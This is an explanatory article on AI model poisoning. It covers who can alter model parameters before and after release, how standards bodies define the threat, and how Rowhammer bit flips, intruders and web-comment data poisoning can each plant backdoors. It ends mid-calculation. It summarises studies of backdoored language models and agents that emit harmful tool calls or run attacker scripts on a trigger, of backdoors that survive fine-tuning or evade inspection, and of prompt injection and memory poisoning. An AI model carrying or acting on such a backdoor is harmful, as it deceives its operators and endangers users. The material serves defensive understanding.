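# Development-time and runtime model poisoning: how the attacker's access to the parameters differs

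## What model poisoning is and where the parameters are kept

Model poisoning is tampering that changes how an AI model behaves. Development-time model poisoning happens before release, when an attacker corrupts the training data, the environment in which engineers build the model, or a ready-made model that the engineers get from a supplier. Runtime model poisoning happens later, when an attacker alters the model inside a live system. In most cases the attacker aims to change the model's parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine its output for a given input. Large language models have billions of them. From the first training run to the model's use in a live system, copies of the parameters are kept in several places, each controlled by different people.

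### A backdoored classifier

Imagine a very simple classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into stop signs and speed-limit signs. It takes two measurements from each photograph: $r$, the redness of the sign on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q$, which is 1 if a small white square appears on the sign and 0 if not. It then computes a score,

$$s = 4r - 2 + wq$$

and answers "stop" if the score is above zero and "speed limit" otherwise. The parameters are 4, −2 and $w$. Training on honest photographs leaves $w$ at 0, because white squares have nothing to do with what a sign means, and a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 scores 1.6 with or without one.

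Now suppose someone changes $w$ to −5. The same stop sign still scores 1.6 without a white square on it. With the square, it scores −3.4, and the classifier labels it "speed limit". The classifier has a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. The pattern, here the white square, is called the trigger.

Researchers usually report two figures for an attack like this. Benign accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. If the classifier gets 960 of 1,000 ordinary photographs right before the change, it gets the same 960 right afterwards, because $q$ is 0 in all the photographs and $w$ drops out of the sum. Attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. With $w$ at −5, it is 100% for stop signs, because the square subtracts 5 from a score that is at most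 2. A smaller change, to −1, would flip only signs with a redness of 0.75 or less. If 300 of 500 test signs are in that range, the attack success rate is 60%. Benign accuracy is 96% in all of these versions, so a tester who measures only benign accuracy cannot tell them apart.

An attacker can get $w$ to −5 in more than one way. In data poisoning, the attacker adds photographs of stop signs with white squares to the training set, labelled as speed-limit signs, and training lowers $w$ until the scores fit the labels. The attacker can also skip training and write −5 over the 0, in a file or in memory. Gu and colleagues used data poisoning against real image classifiers in 2017. Their attack, BadNets, was the first backdoor poisoning attack, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue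 of attacks on AI. Gu's group added a small patch as a trigger to some of the training images and changed their labels to the class they wanted. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and a word or phrase against language models.

In a real neural network, no single parameter stands for "white square". OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* points out that a model contains no code to review for backdoors and that its parameters "make no sense to the human eye". (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that works on software security; its AI Exchange is an open catalogue of threats to AI systems and controls against them.) Poisoning can also work without a backdoor, by spoiling the output on regular inputs. The same document calls this "sabotage" and describes it as relatively easy to detect, since ordinary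 tests show the damage.

### From raw data to processor memory

Suppose a company builds a full-sized version of the sign classifier. It starts with raw data, in this case photographs and their labels, and has no parameters yet. Strangers may have write access to this data. Developers of large models often collect their data from the web, and a published dataset is sometimes only a list of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the expired or available domains behind such a list and replace the content. Once the photographs are inside the company, data engineers and labellers can normally change them. Application engineers may need to see the data but not change it, which is one reason OWASP AI Exchange recommends separate storage areas with separate access rights.

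The training job is the program that produces the parameters. It starts from random numbers, or from the parameters of a supplier's model, and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on the training data. During training, the parameters are in the memory of the training machines, and the job makes nearly all the changes to them. Model engineers have indirect write access because they set the code and configuration, and the machines' administrators can usually access everything on them. Third-party libraries also run inside the development environment, where a malicious one could access both the training data and the parameters.

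The training job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, so that engineers can resume after a crash or compare stages of training. Checkpoints are kept in ordinary file storage. The account that runs the job needs write access to that storage, and in many teams most of the engineers on the project have it too. If someone changes the parameters in a checkpoint, any training that continues from it starts with the changed parameters.

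Engineers then pick one checkpoint and turn it into a release file, often after converting the numbers to a more compact format. The release normally also includes configuration, the code that runs the model and, for language models, the tokenizer that cuts text into pieces. A change to any of these can change the model's behaviour. An automated release process and a few maintainers have write access. After approval, nobody should edit the release, and any correction becomes a new version. The approved version is the reference copy that engineers can compare later copies against.

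A deployment tool copies the release to a production disk, either in the server that will run the model or on storage that many servers share. The deployment account and the system administrators can write to this copy. The serving software, which loads the model and answers requests with it, only needs to read the copy.

The last copy of the parameters is the one used to compute outputs. The serving software loads it from disk into main memory and usually on into the memory of a graphics processor. The serving process can write to this copy, as can the operating system beneath it and, on rented machines, the cloud operator's software beneath that. After loading, there is little legitimate reason to write to it except to switch to a new version or add an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes the behaviour of a base model. Users send inputs and receive outputs but cannot write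 to the parameters. Unlike a change on disk, a change made only in memory is lost when the software restarts and reads the disk again.

The people responsible for protecting the parameters may work for different companies. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* describes how responsibility depends on the arrangement. If a customer uses a hosted model, the supplier controls the parameters from training through to memory, and the customer controls only what surrounds the model, such as prompts and retrieved documents. A customer who runs a supplier's model becomes responsible for the parameters once they are on the production disk. An organisation that trains its own model is responsible for them throughout, and one that fine-tunes a hosted model shares responsibility with the host.

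### The OWASP definitions

OWASP AI Exchange defines development-time model poisoning "in the broad sense" as manipulating the engineering environment or the supply chain in order to alter the model's behaviour. It has three types:

- Data poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the data the model learns from.
- Development-environment model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the parameters themselves or with anything else that engineers use to produce the model, for example a configuration file, a software library or the training code.
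- Supply-chain model poisoning, in which an organisation uses a supplied, already trained model that an attacker has manipulated.

The second type appears as "development-environment model poisoning" in the list of types, as "Direct development-time model poisoning" in the heading of the section that explains it, and as "Direct development-environment model poisoning" in the overview's threat matrix. The shorter phrase "development-time model poisoning" can therefore mean either the whole family or this one type.

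The types also overlap, because supply-chain poisoning depends on whose model it was when the tampering happened, not on the technique. A dishonest supplier may have poisoned the training data or edited the parameters directly, and in either case the buyer could not have guarded the parameters at the time. "Development-time" poisoning can also happen after deployment. Some operators keep training a live model on data from its users, so a user who feeds it false examples is poisoning the training data of a system already in production.

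OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* defines "direct runtime model poisoning" as manipulating the model's behaviour by altering the parameters within the live system. The matrix lists it under "Break into deployed model" and adds the word "reprogramming". The definition also covers attackers who compromise the model's input or output logic. In the sign classifier, the input logic would be the code that resizes a photograph, and the output logic would be the table that turns "class 1" into the word "stop". An attacker could swap two entries in that table so that every stop sign comes out as a speed limit. The parameters would stay as the engineers approved them, so comparing them with the reference copy would not reveal the change.

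### NIST, MITRE and the EU

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning in the training stage. In data poisoning, the adversary controls part of the training data; in model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. They find model poisoning most often in supply chains and in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. Their list of attacks on deployed models includes misleading inputs and the extraction of private information, but not the rewriting of parameters. They also leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity. They once describe model poisoning as directly modifying "the trained ML model", which could include a deployed copy, but their glossary ties poisoning to the training stage. The report is voluntary guidance, but an organisation that adopts its vocabulary for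 an AI security policy should therefore check that another policy covers the parameters on its servers.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attack techniques against AI called ATLAS, whose definitions also appear in its catalogue of defences, D3FEND. The entry *Manipulate AI Model* covers direct changes to a model's behaviour and the insertion of malicious code, but doesn't mention a lifecycle stage. It has three narrower entries beneath it. *Poison AI Model* includes editing the weights, further fine-tuning and training on poisoned data. *Modify AI Model Architecture* includes adding processing before or after the model, which is close to OWASP's input and output logic. *Embed Malware* covers malicious code in model files, which may run commands or steal data while the model still works as expected. Tampering with the training set also has a separate entry,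 *Poison Training Data*, so an analyst could file one data poisoning attack in two places. An incident report that gives only the code for *Manipulate AI Model* doesn't show whether the attacker was in the training environment or on the production server.

The EU AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. Its Article 15, which sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, appears to use "model poisoning" in a narrow sense. This reading is based on the scope of prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of such systems. The scope includes measures against attacks on the training dataset "(data poisoning), or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)". The OWASP project reports contributing 70 pages to this draft standard but uses the term differently.

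The difference matters in at least two cases. In the first, a hospital buys a trained model that someone has tampered with and puts it straight into service. OWASP's contributors would call this supply-chain model poisoning, but it is doubtful that the draft standard's wording covers it, because nobody used the component in training. In the second, an intruder rewrites the parameters on a live server, which that wording does not cover.

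The provider may still have a duty in either case. The list of attacks is not closed, because it introduces measures to include "where appropriate". The Act also imposes a general duty, which Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, summarises as resilience to third parties' attempts to alter a system's use or performance, with model poisoning as one example among several. Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also mentions attacks through a system's digital assets and the underlying infrastructure. Live tampering therefore probably falls under the general duty but not under the specific measures against "model poisoning", so a compliance checklist based only on the named attacks would omit it.

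### Theft and prompt injection

Poisoning attacks a model's integrity, so that it no longer behaves as its developers approved, whereas model theft attacks its confidentiality by copying the parameters without changing them. OWASP AI Exchange uses "direct runtime model leak" for breaking into a live system to take the parameters, and has a separate term for reconstructing a model through ordinary queries. Measurements of response time, power use or electromagnetic emissions can also reveal details of the model. Theft can help an attacker prepare other attacks, since a thief can experiment on the copy unobserved, and Vassilev and colleagues remark that extracting a model is often a step towards another attack rather than the goal. But someone who can read a parameter file cannot necessarily write to it, and someone who poisons training data may never see the finished parameters.

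Prompt injection places an attacker's instructions in untrusted text, such as a web page that a language model will summarise. It works when the application joins that text and trusted instructions into a single input. The attack changes neither the parameters nor the code around them, so the approved model is still running and gives its usual answers once the hostile text is gone from its input. A backdoor trigger also arrives in the input, but it works only because somebody altered the model beforehand.

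Hostile text sometimes stays in a system after the request that delivered it. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a customer-support system whose agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) share a store of product knowledge. An adversary sends in a support request containing an invented return policy, one agent saves a summary of it, and other agents repeat the policy to customers until someone finds the entry and deletes it. OWASP AI Exchange calls this "persistent memory poisoning" and likens it to data poisoning, which it defines broadly enough to include data that an application adds to a model's input. The attack doesn't change the parameters, however, so neither retraining the model nor restoring the reference copy would remove the false policy.

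## What each attacker can read, write and test

To poison a model, an attacker needs write access to something that determines its parameters. The four attackers considered here have different kinds of access. A data supplier is an outsider who can get examples into the training data but has no account on the developer's systems. An insider works in the training environment or has taken over the account of someone who does. An intruder has broken into a production server and gained administrator rights. A tenant rents computing time on the machine where the model runs. The tenant has no rights over the model's memory but can disturb it, usually with Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing physically neighbouring rows of memory.

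The tenant is easy to leave out of a list of threats. In slides that NIST published, Vassilev sorts attackers' capabilities into control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code and query access. A tenant who flips a few bits has little control over the model, but is making a change that query access doesn't allow.

| | Data supplier | Insider | Intruder | Tenant |
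|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the parameters | None of the finished values | Full, at every checkpoint | Full, from disk or memory | None directly; needs a public or stolen copy |
| Amount the attacker can write | Some of the training examples | All parameters, and often data and code | All parameters and the serving software | A few bits, where the hardware allows |
| Ability to train and test the change | On a stand-in model | On the real model, with the developer's own tests | On a stolen copy, then on the live model | On a separate copy of the model |
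| Deployed copies reached | All copies of the release | All copies of the release | One server, or all copies that load a shared file | Copies on the shared machine |
| Persistence | Until the developer retrains without the data, unless later training removes it sooner | Until the developer withdraws the release, unless later training removes it sooner | Until someone restores the file and the copies reload | Until the copy reloads from disk |

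The data supplier has the least control over the result. The supplier normally cannot see the rest of the data or the settings of the training job. At best, the supplier can test the attack on a stand-in model trained on similar data, but the real model may not learn the same thing. If the attack does work, it reaches every copy of the released model, and the supplier does not have to break into any system.

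The insider can run the developer's own tests on a poisoned model until it passes. Someone outside the company may have nearly the same power. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) considers an attacker who can read and write the full weight file of a base model, such as a malicious maintainer, the holder of a compromised publishing account, or someone who intercepts the file between a download mirror and the user. This attacker doesn't need the victim's private training data or future prompts. Google (2025) points out on its security blog that models pass from one stage to the next through repositories called model hubs, and that anyone who has compromised that infrastructure could alter the weights.

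*Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker weaker than an intruder with administrator rights, namely a malicious script that a user downloads and runs. Such a script may be able to overwrite some weights, but is unlikely to run the whole model and work out which weights matter. The attack therefore requires knowledge only of the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers), not of the weight values. The attacker trains a very narrow network in advance to respond to the trigger, then writes it over an equally narrow slice of the victim's model. On the image classifier VGG-16, this gave an attack success rate of 100% and lowered accuracy on inputs without the trigger by 0.02%.

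The tenant cannot read the victim's memory, so has to get the parameters from somewhere else. In the attack described in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses a few queries to identify which open model the service runs, then downloads the public weights and searches them offline for the best bits to flip. Only the flipping happens on the victim's machine. If the operator has fine-tuned the model privately, the public copy will differ from the one in memory, and the flips may not have the planned effect. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker can also profile the machine's memory chips beforehand to learn which bits will flip.

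### The attacker's problem before release

An attacker with access to the parameters before release can change any number of them by any amount. The difficulty is that users may change them again afterwards. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker three goals: the trigger must produce the response the attacker wants, the model must answer normally without the trigger, and the backdoor must still work after users fine-tune the model on clean data. The attacker has no control after release and doesn't know how users will fine-tune the model.

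Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters, $\text{ASR}$ for attack success rate and $\text{BA}$ for benign accuracy. The attacker looks for a $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) \ge p, \qquad \text{BA}(\theta) \ge b, \qquad \text{ASR}(U(\theta)) \ge p'.$$

Here $b$ is the accuracy the developer requires before release, and $U$ is the later training, which turns $\theta$ into new parameters. The attacker wants a success rate of at least $p$ at release and $p'$ after that training. Since the attacker doesn't know $U$, $\theta$ has to work for many possible $U$.

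Ordinary tests contain no triggers, so the attacker can often meet the condition on benign accuracy easily. More thorough tests may also miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a malicious trainer could add a backdoor to any machine learning model so that nobody without a secret key could feasibly find even one input on which the original and poisoned versions differ. That result assumes that the tester can only send inputs and see outputs. For certain algorithms that learn from random features of the data, no feasible test can detect the backdoor even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

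*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$. In the later layers, small changes in the input cannot cause very large changes in the output, and large changes cannot cause very small ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a bounded range. A malicious trainer changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn, and keeps a secret pattern. The trainer can add this pattern to an input to get a very different input that produces almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can find such pairs of inputs in a reasonable time.

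A tester with all the weights and unlimited computing power can barely do better than guessing at telling poisoned models from clean ones when $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The tester's advantage over guessing shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{m/n}$. The proof rules out a general guarantee that inspecting the weights will find a backdoor. It doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, because it doesn't cover networks that train their first layer, as large language models normally do.

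Surviving later training is usually harder than passing the tests. Cui and colleagues found that representative earlier attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a similar decline for a backdoor that makes a language model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning on an unrelated news-classification task, the attack success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on the new task was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model that had never had the backdoor, so its accuracy would have given a new owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

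Why some backdoors survive better than others follows partly from how training works. Each step of fine-tuning changes the parameters by $-\eta g_c$, where $\eta$ is a small number and $g_c$ is the gradient of the error on clean data, the direction in which that error rises fastest. If $L_b$ is the error on the attacker's task and $g_b$ is its gradient, the step changes $L_b$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta \, g_b \cdot g_c .$$

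Honest training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, making the product $g_b \cdot g_c$ positive, and erases it when they point in opposite directions.

Cui and colleagues used this by searching for trigger words that align the gradients, measured at the output of the model's last layer rather than over all the parameters. With an ordinary trigger, the similarity between the gradients was 0.20, where 1 means the same direction, and clean fine-tuning on a sentiment task cut the attack success rate from 100% to 70%. With an optimised trigger, the similarity was 0.60 and the success rate stayed at 100%. The users in this test fine-tuned on the task the attacker had prepared for, but the backdoor also survived later training on other tasks.

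An experimenter who lets the attacker and the developer train on the same examples can easily overestimate how likely a backdoor is to survive. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) avoids this in its tests of software-engineering agents by giving the attacker and the developer separate sets of tasks. To show the effect of each training stage, it measures attack success at release, after the developer's supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning (in which the model learns from rewards).

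An insider, unlike a data supplier, can wait until just before release to change the model. The change then only has to survive what customers do to it, whereas a change to an early checkpoint also has to survive the rest of the developer's training.

### The attacker's problem in memory

The tenant, by contrast, attacks a model that has finished training, so no further training will gradually undo the change. But the tenant can change very few bits. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports at most eight bit flips on one graphics card.

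Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BitHydra*, express the problem as a search for at most $k$ bit flips that minimise a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. In their case, the loss measures how likely the model is to end its answer, because the attack aims to make answers needlessly long and expensive. Roy and colleagues wanted a backdoor and added two practical conditions. The attacker can use only the flips that the particular memory chips produce, and accuracy on ordinary inputs must stay above a minimum. Combining the conditions gives

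$$\min_{B'} \; L(B') \quad \text{subject to} \quad |F| \le k, \quad F \subseteq V, \quad \text{BA}(B') \ge b.$$

$B'$ stands for the bits of the altered parameters, and $F$ is the set of flips that turns the approved parameters into the altered ones. $V$ is the set of flips that the hardware allows, and $b$ is now the lowest accuracy at which the service still seems to work. $V$ is small. Roy and colleagues cite a measurement in which only 0.05% of memory cells were vulnerable. The positions of the vulnerable cells and the direction in which they flip, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, differ even between chips of the same type. Hammering also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose, and $F$ has to include those.

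The sign classifier's approved parameters (4, −2 and $w$ = 0) show how much the flipped bit's position matters. Suppose the serving software stores each parameter as an 8-bit whole number, which it multiplies by 0.04 to get the parameter's value. The 4 is stored as 100, the −2 as −50, and $w$ as 00000000 in binary. The leftmost bit counts for −128, so flipping it changes $w$ to −128 × 0.04 = −5.12. That single flip plants the backdoor, and the classifier then labels every stop sign that has a white square as "speed limit".

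But that is the only one of the model's 24 bits that works. Flipping any other bit of $w$ makes it positive, which pushes signs with a white square towards "stop". If the hammering also flips the leftmost bit of the stored 100, the redness parameter drops from 4 to −1.12, and the classifier labels every sign "speed limit", with or without a square, which the operator would soon notice.

### Why an intruder escapes the bit limit

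The limit $k$ comes from the difficulty of disturbing memory from outside. An intruder with administrator rights can instead write through the operating system, where replacing a whole file is no harder than changing one bit. The intruder can copy the parameters to another machine, train a backdoor into them there, test the result and replace the original with it. The new parameters must load in the serving software and keep the service working, but the intruder can change as many of them as necessary.

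Researchers often limit how much an intruder changes the weights, although an intruder could exceed these limits. Qi and colleagues limit the number of weights changed. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), which considers someone who hacks the server that hosts the weights, limits how far any one weight can move. These limits help preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, but checking the file's hash, a short value computed from its contents, would almost certainly detect even a small change.

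A tenant can sometimes become an intruder. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in a page table, which determines what part of a graphics card's memory a program can reach. By corrupting an entry for their own program, they gained read and write access to all the memory on the card, and from there administrator rights on the whole machine. An attacker with this access can read the parameters as well as change them, and is no longer limited by $k$. The attack worked on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error-correcting memory switched off. Such memory can correct or detect small numbers of flipped bits, but the researchers found two cloud providers that leave it off by default on cards of this kind.

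### Comparing a live model with its reference copy

OWASP AI Exchange recommends recording checksums or fingerprints of the approved weights after training, and comparing them before deployment and at each update. Suppose engineers compute a hash of the reference copy on the day of release. If an intruder changes a production copy a month later, its hash will no longer match. But if an insider changed the parameters the day before release, the reference copy is already poisoned. Every exact copy of it will match, so the comparison will not detect the poisoning.

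HiddenLayer, an AI security company, makes a similar point about the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored software libraries went undetected for months, partly because they had a valid digital signature.

Defenders usually have no clean version of a poisoned model to compare it with. Retraining on the same clean data from a different random start would change parameters throughout the model. A hash can therefore reveal only changes made after it was computed. Controls on training data, by contrast, can miss tampering that happens after they are applied. OWASP AI Exchange warns that distorting the data to disrupt triggers doesn't work against an attacker who can alter the data afterwards.

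The hash also has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. If it is stored next to the model on the production server, an intruder can replace both. An attacker who has taken over a publishing account can upload a poisoned model with a matching hash. Someone who can only intercept the download cannot replace the hash if the user gets it from the publisher by another route. The program that compares the hashes needs the same protection, because an intruder with administrator rights could alter it to always report a match.

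Checking the file on disk misses a change made only in memory, and even restarting the program may not restore the approved parameters. Operating systems often keep recently read files in memory, in the page cache, and use that copy the next time a program opens the file. BitHydra, by Yan and colleagues, describes earlier attacks that flip bits in the cached copy, so the victim's program later loads the altered parameters while the file on disk stays intact.

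While the altered copy is loaded in memory, it differs from the approved one, and a comparison can in principle find the difference. Roy and colleagues write that attacks of this kind leave "no forensic traces", which may be true once the memory has been cleared. Serving software may convert the parameters as it loads them or combine them with an adapter, so the reference has to be in the same form as the copy in memory. The comparison must also cover more than the parameters. In one of the GPUBreach experiments, changing a single branch in a mathematics library's code on the graphics card cut the accuracy of image models from as much as 80% to zero without changing the parameters.

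### An invented service with 200 copies

This example uses invented figures. A service runs 200 copies of a model, each on its own server, and divides 100,000 requests a day equally and at random among them, so each copy answers 500 a day.

If the release is poisoned, all 200 copies have the backdoor, and any request that contains the trigger can activate it. Every copy matches the reference hash. Restarting the servers just reloads the same parameters, so the operator needs a different release.

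Now suppose the release is clean and a tenant alters one copy in memory. The change affects 0.5% of requests, or 500 a day, until that copy reloads from disk. If the change is a backdoor, each request with the trigger has a 1 in 200 chance of reaching the altered copy, so the attacker needs 139 attempts for a slightly better than even chance of reaching it at least once ($1 - 0.995^{139} \approx 0.502$). A change that needs no trigger, such as one that makes answers longer, affects any user whose request reaches that copy. Comparing the parameters in memory across the servers would show that one copy differs from the other 199.

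Suppose the servers run 200 copies of a model, all loaded from one shared file, and an intruder replaces that file. This has no effect at first, because every copy already has the approved parameters in memory. If ten copies reload each day in rotation, 50 of them have the intruder's version after five days and answer 25% of requests. After 20 days, all 200 have it.

If engineers discover the replacement at the end of the fifth day and restore the file, a check of the disk will pass again. But 50 copies will still have the intruder's parameters in memory and will keep answering 25,000 requests a day. If the engineers wait for the normal rotation, the first ten of these copies will reload on day 21 and the last ten on day 25.

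## Poisoning from outside the developer's environment

An attacker without an account on any of the developer's systems can still poison a model by supplying training data, an update to a model that several organisations train together, or a complete model that the developer then builds on. An attacker who plants training data cannot set any parameters directly, whereas one who supplies a complete model can set them all.

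### From planted examples to changed parameters

The road-sign classifier computes the score $s = 4r - 2 + wq$, where $r$ is the sign's redness and $q$ is 1 if the sign has a white square on it. During training, the job turns this score into a probability that the sign is a stop sign,

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

and compares it with the label $y$, which is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for a speed-limit sign. It then changes $w$ by

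$$\Delta w = -\eta \,(p - y)\, q,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, a small number that the engineers choose. Honest photographs contain no white squares, so $q$ is 0 and $w$ stays at 0.

Now suppose an attacker plants a photograph of a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 and a white square, labelled as a speed-limit sign. The score is 1.6 and $p$ is 0.83, but the label is 0. With a step size of 0.1, $w$ falls by 0.083. A second photograph of the same kind lowers $w$ by slightly less, because the classifier is now a little less sure that it is looking at a stop sign. After 24 of them, $w$ is about −1.61, the score is just below zero, and the classifier labels such signs "speed limit". (The planted photographs also affect the 4 and the −2, but the honest ones correct these, so the calculation leaves them fixed.)

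The attacker chose the photographs but not the value of $w$. If the engineers halve the step size, the attack needs 48 photographs. Lowering $w$ to −5 at the original step size would take nearly 350, because each photograph changes $w$ less as the classifier gets closer to fitting the false label.

In a network with billions of parameters, the attacker cannot predict which ones will change, and the result also depends on chance. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to make a hidden, harmful tool call (a request to run a program) when a trigger was present. One group of four training runs used the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their final training errors were within 0.007 of each other, but their attack success rates ranged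 from 23% to 99.7%.

The sign classifier also suggests why the number of planted examples could matter more than their share of the data. Whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 honest photographs, $w$ changes only on the 24 planted ones. In a real network, honest and poisoned examples affect many of the same parameters, so honest data can partly undo the attack, to an extent that has to be measured.

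### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the short pieces a tokenizer cuts text into), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make efficient use of computing power. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

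The researchers' backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To measure the attack's success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output had noticeably broken down.

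The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so the poisoned text made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was no better protected than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

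Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had very little effect on the attack success rate. They also taught a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. This attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples processed in one training step. The researchers hypothesize that the model may need a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

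The result has two important limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. More training on clean text did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour through the whole training process. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running computer commands. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script when a request mentioned a file path containing a certain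 company's name. Such a path can appear in a victim's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger.

With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests. The average success rate on a single try was 50.9%. The higher figure matters to an attacker who can count on many users or repeated requests, but the lower one is better for comparison with other studies' attack success rates. The attack succeeded more often on larger models. Over 32 tries, it succeeded on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion parameters and 51.9% at 1.7 billion, although all three models trained on the same amount of poisoned text.

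With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries for 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single tries. The 0.1% share that worked well was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly's group needed.

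This is compatible with the claim that the necessary number stays constant as models grow, since a harder behaviour that also has to survive post-training may have a higher threshold. The smaller runs by Hu and colleagues cannot settle the question because they trained each of these models only once. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, success over 32 tries was 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three sizes, in order, with no clear trend. Even at the 0.1% share, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The study does show that 250 documents is not a general figure for backdoors in finished products.

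Pallakonda and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more, though only for fine-tuning. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and working backdoors became common only from about 1,000. Raising the poisoned share didn't make up for having too few poisoned examples. Clean examples taught the model when not to make the harmful call. Among the runs that produced a working backdoor, 31 of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones rarely made the call without the trigger, compared with 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones.

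The success of an attack without a narrow trigger can depend on the share of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and to write short answers to general questions. They deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models still picked up the preference, and 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 among 10,000.

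The sign classifier illustrates a likely explanation. Clean photographs don't change $w$ because they never contain a white square. But training on a clean answer to a general question probably changes many of the same parameters as training on a poisoned answer to a similar question, and so counteracts the poisoning. More clean data should therefore weaken a general preference more than it weakens a backdoor with a rare trigger.

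Researchers also usually measure sabotage of ordinary outputs by the share of training text that is poisoned. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates this share to the loss of general quality, measured as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. The relationship varies with model size and training length, so a figure from a small or partly trained model may not hold for a large one.

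### Comments on web pages

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment posted on someone else's web page would reach a language model. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid affecting real sites, they replaced existing comments in the saved pages with poisoned ones and ran the pages through the usual steps for preparing training data. The comment survived the extraction of plain text in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives

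$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

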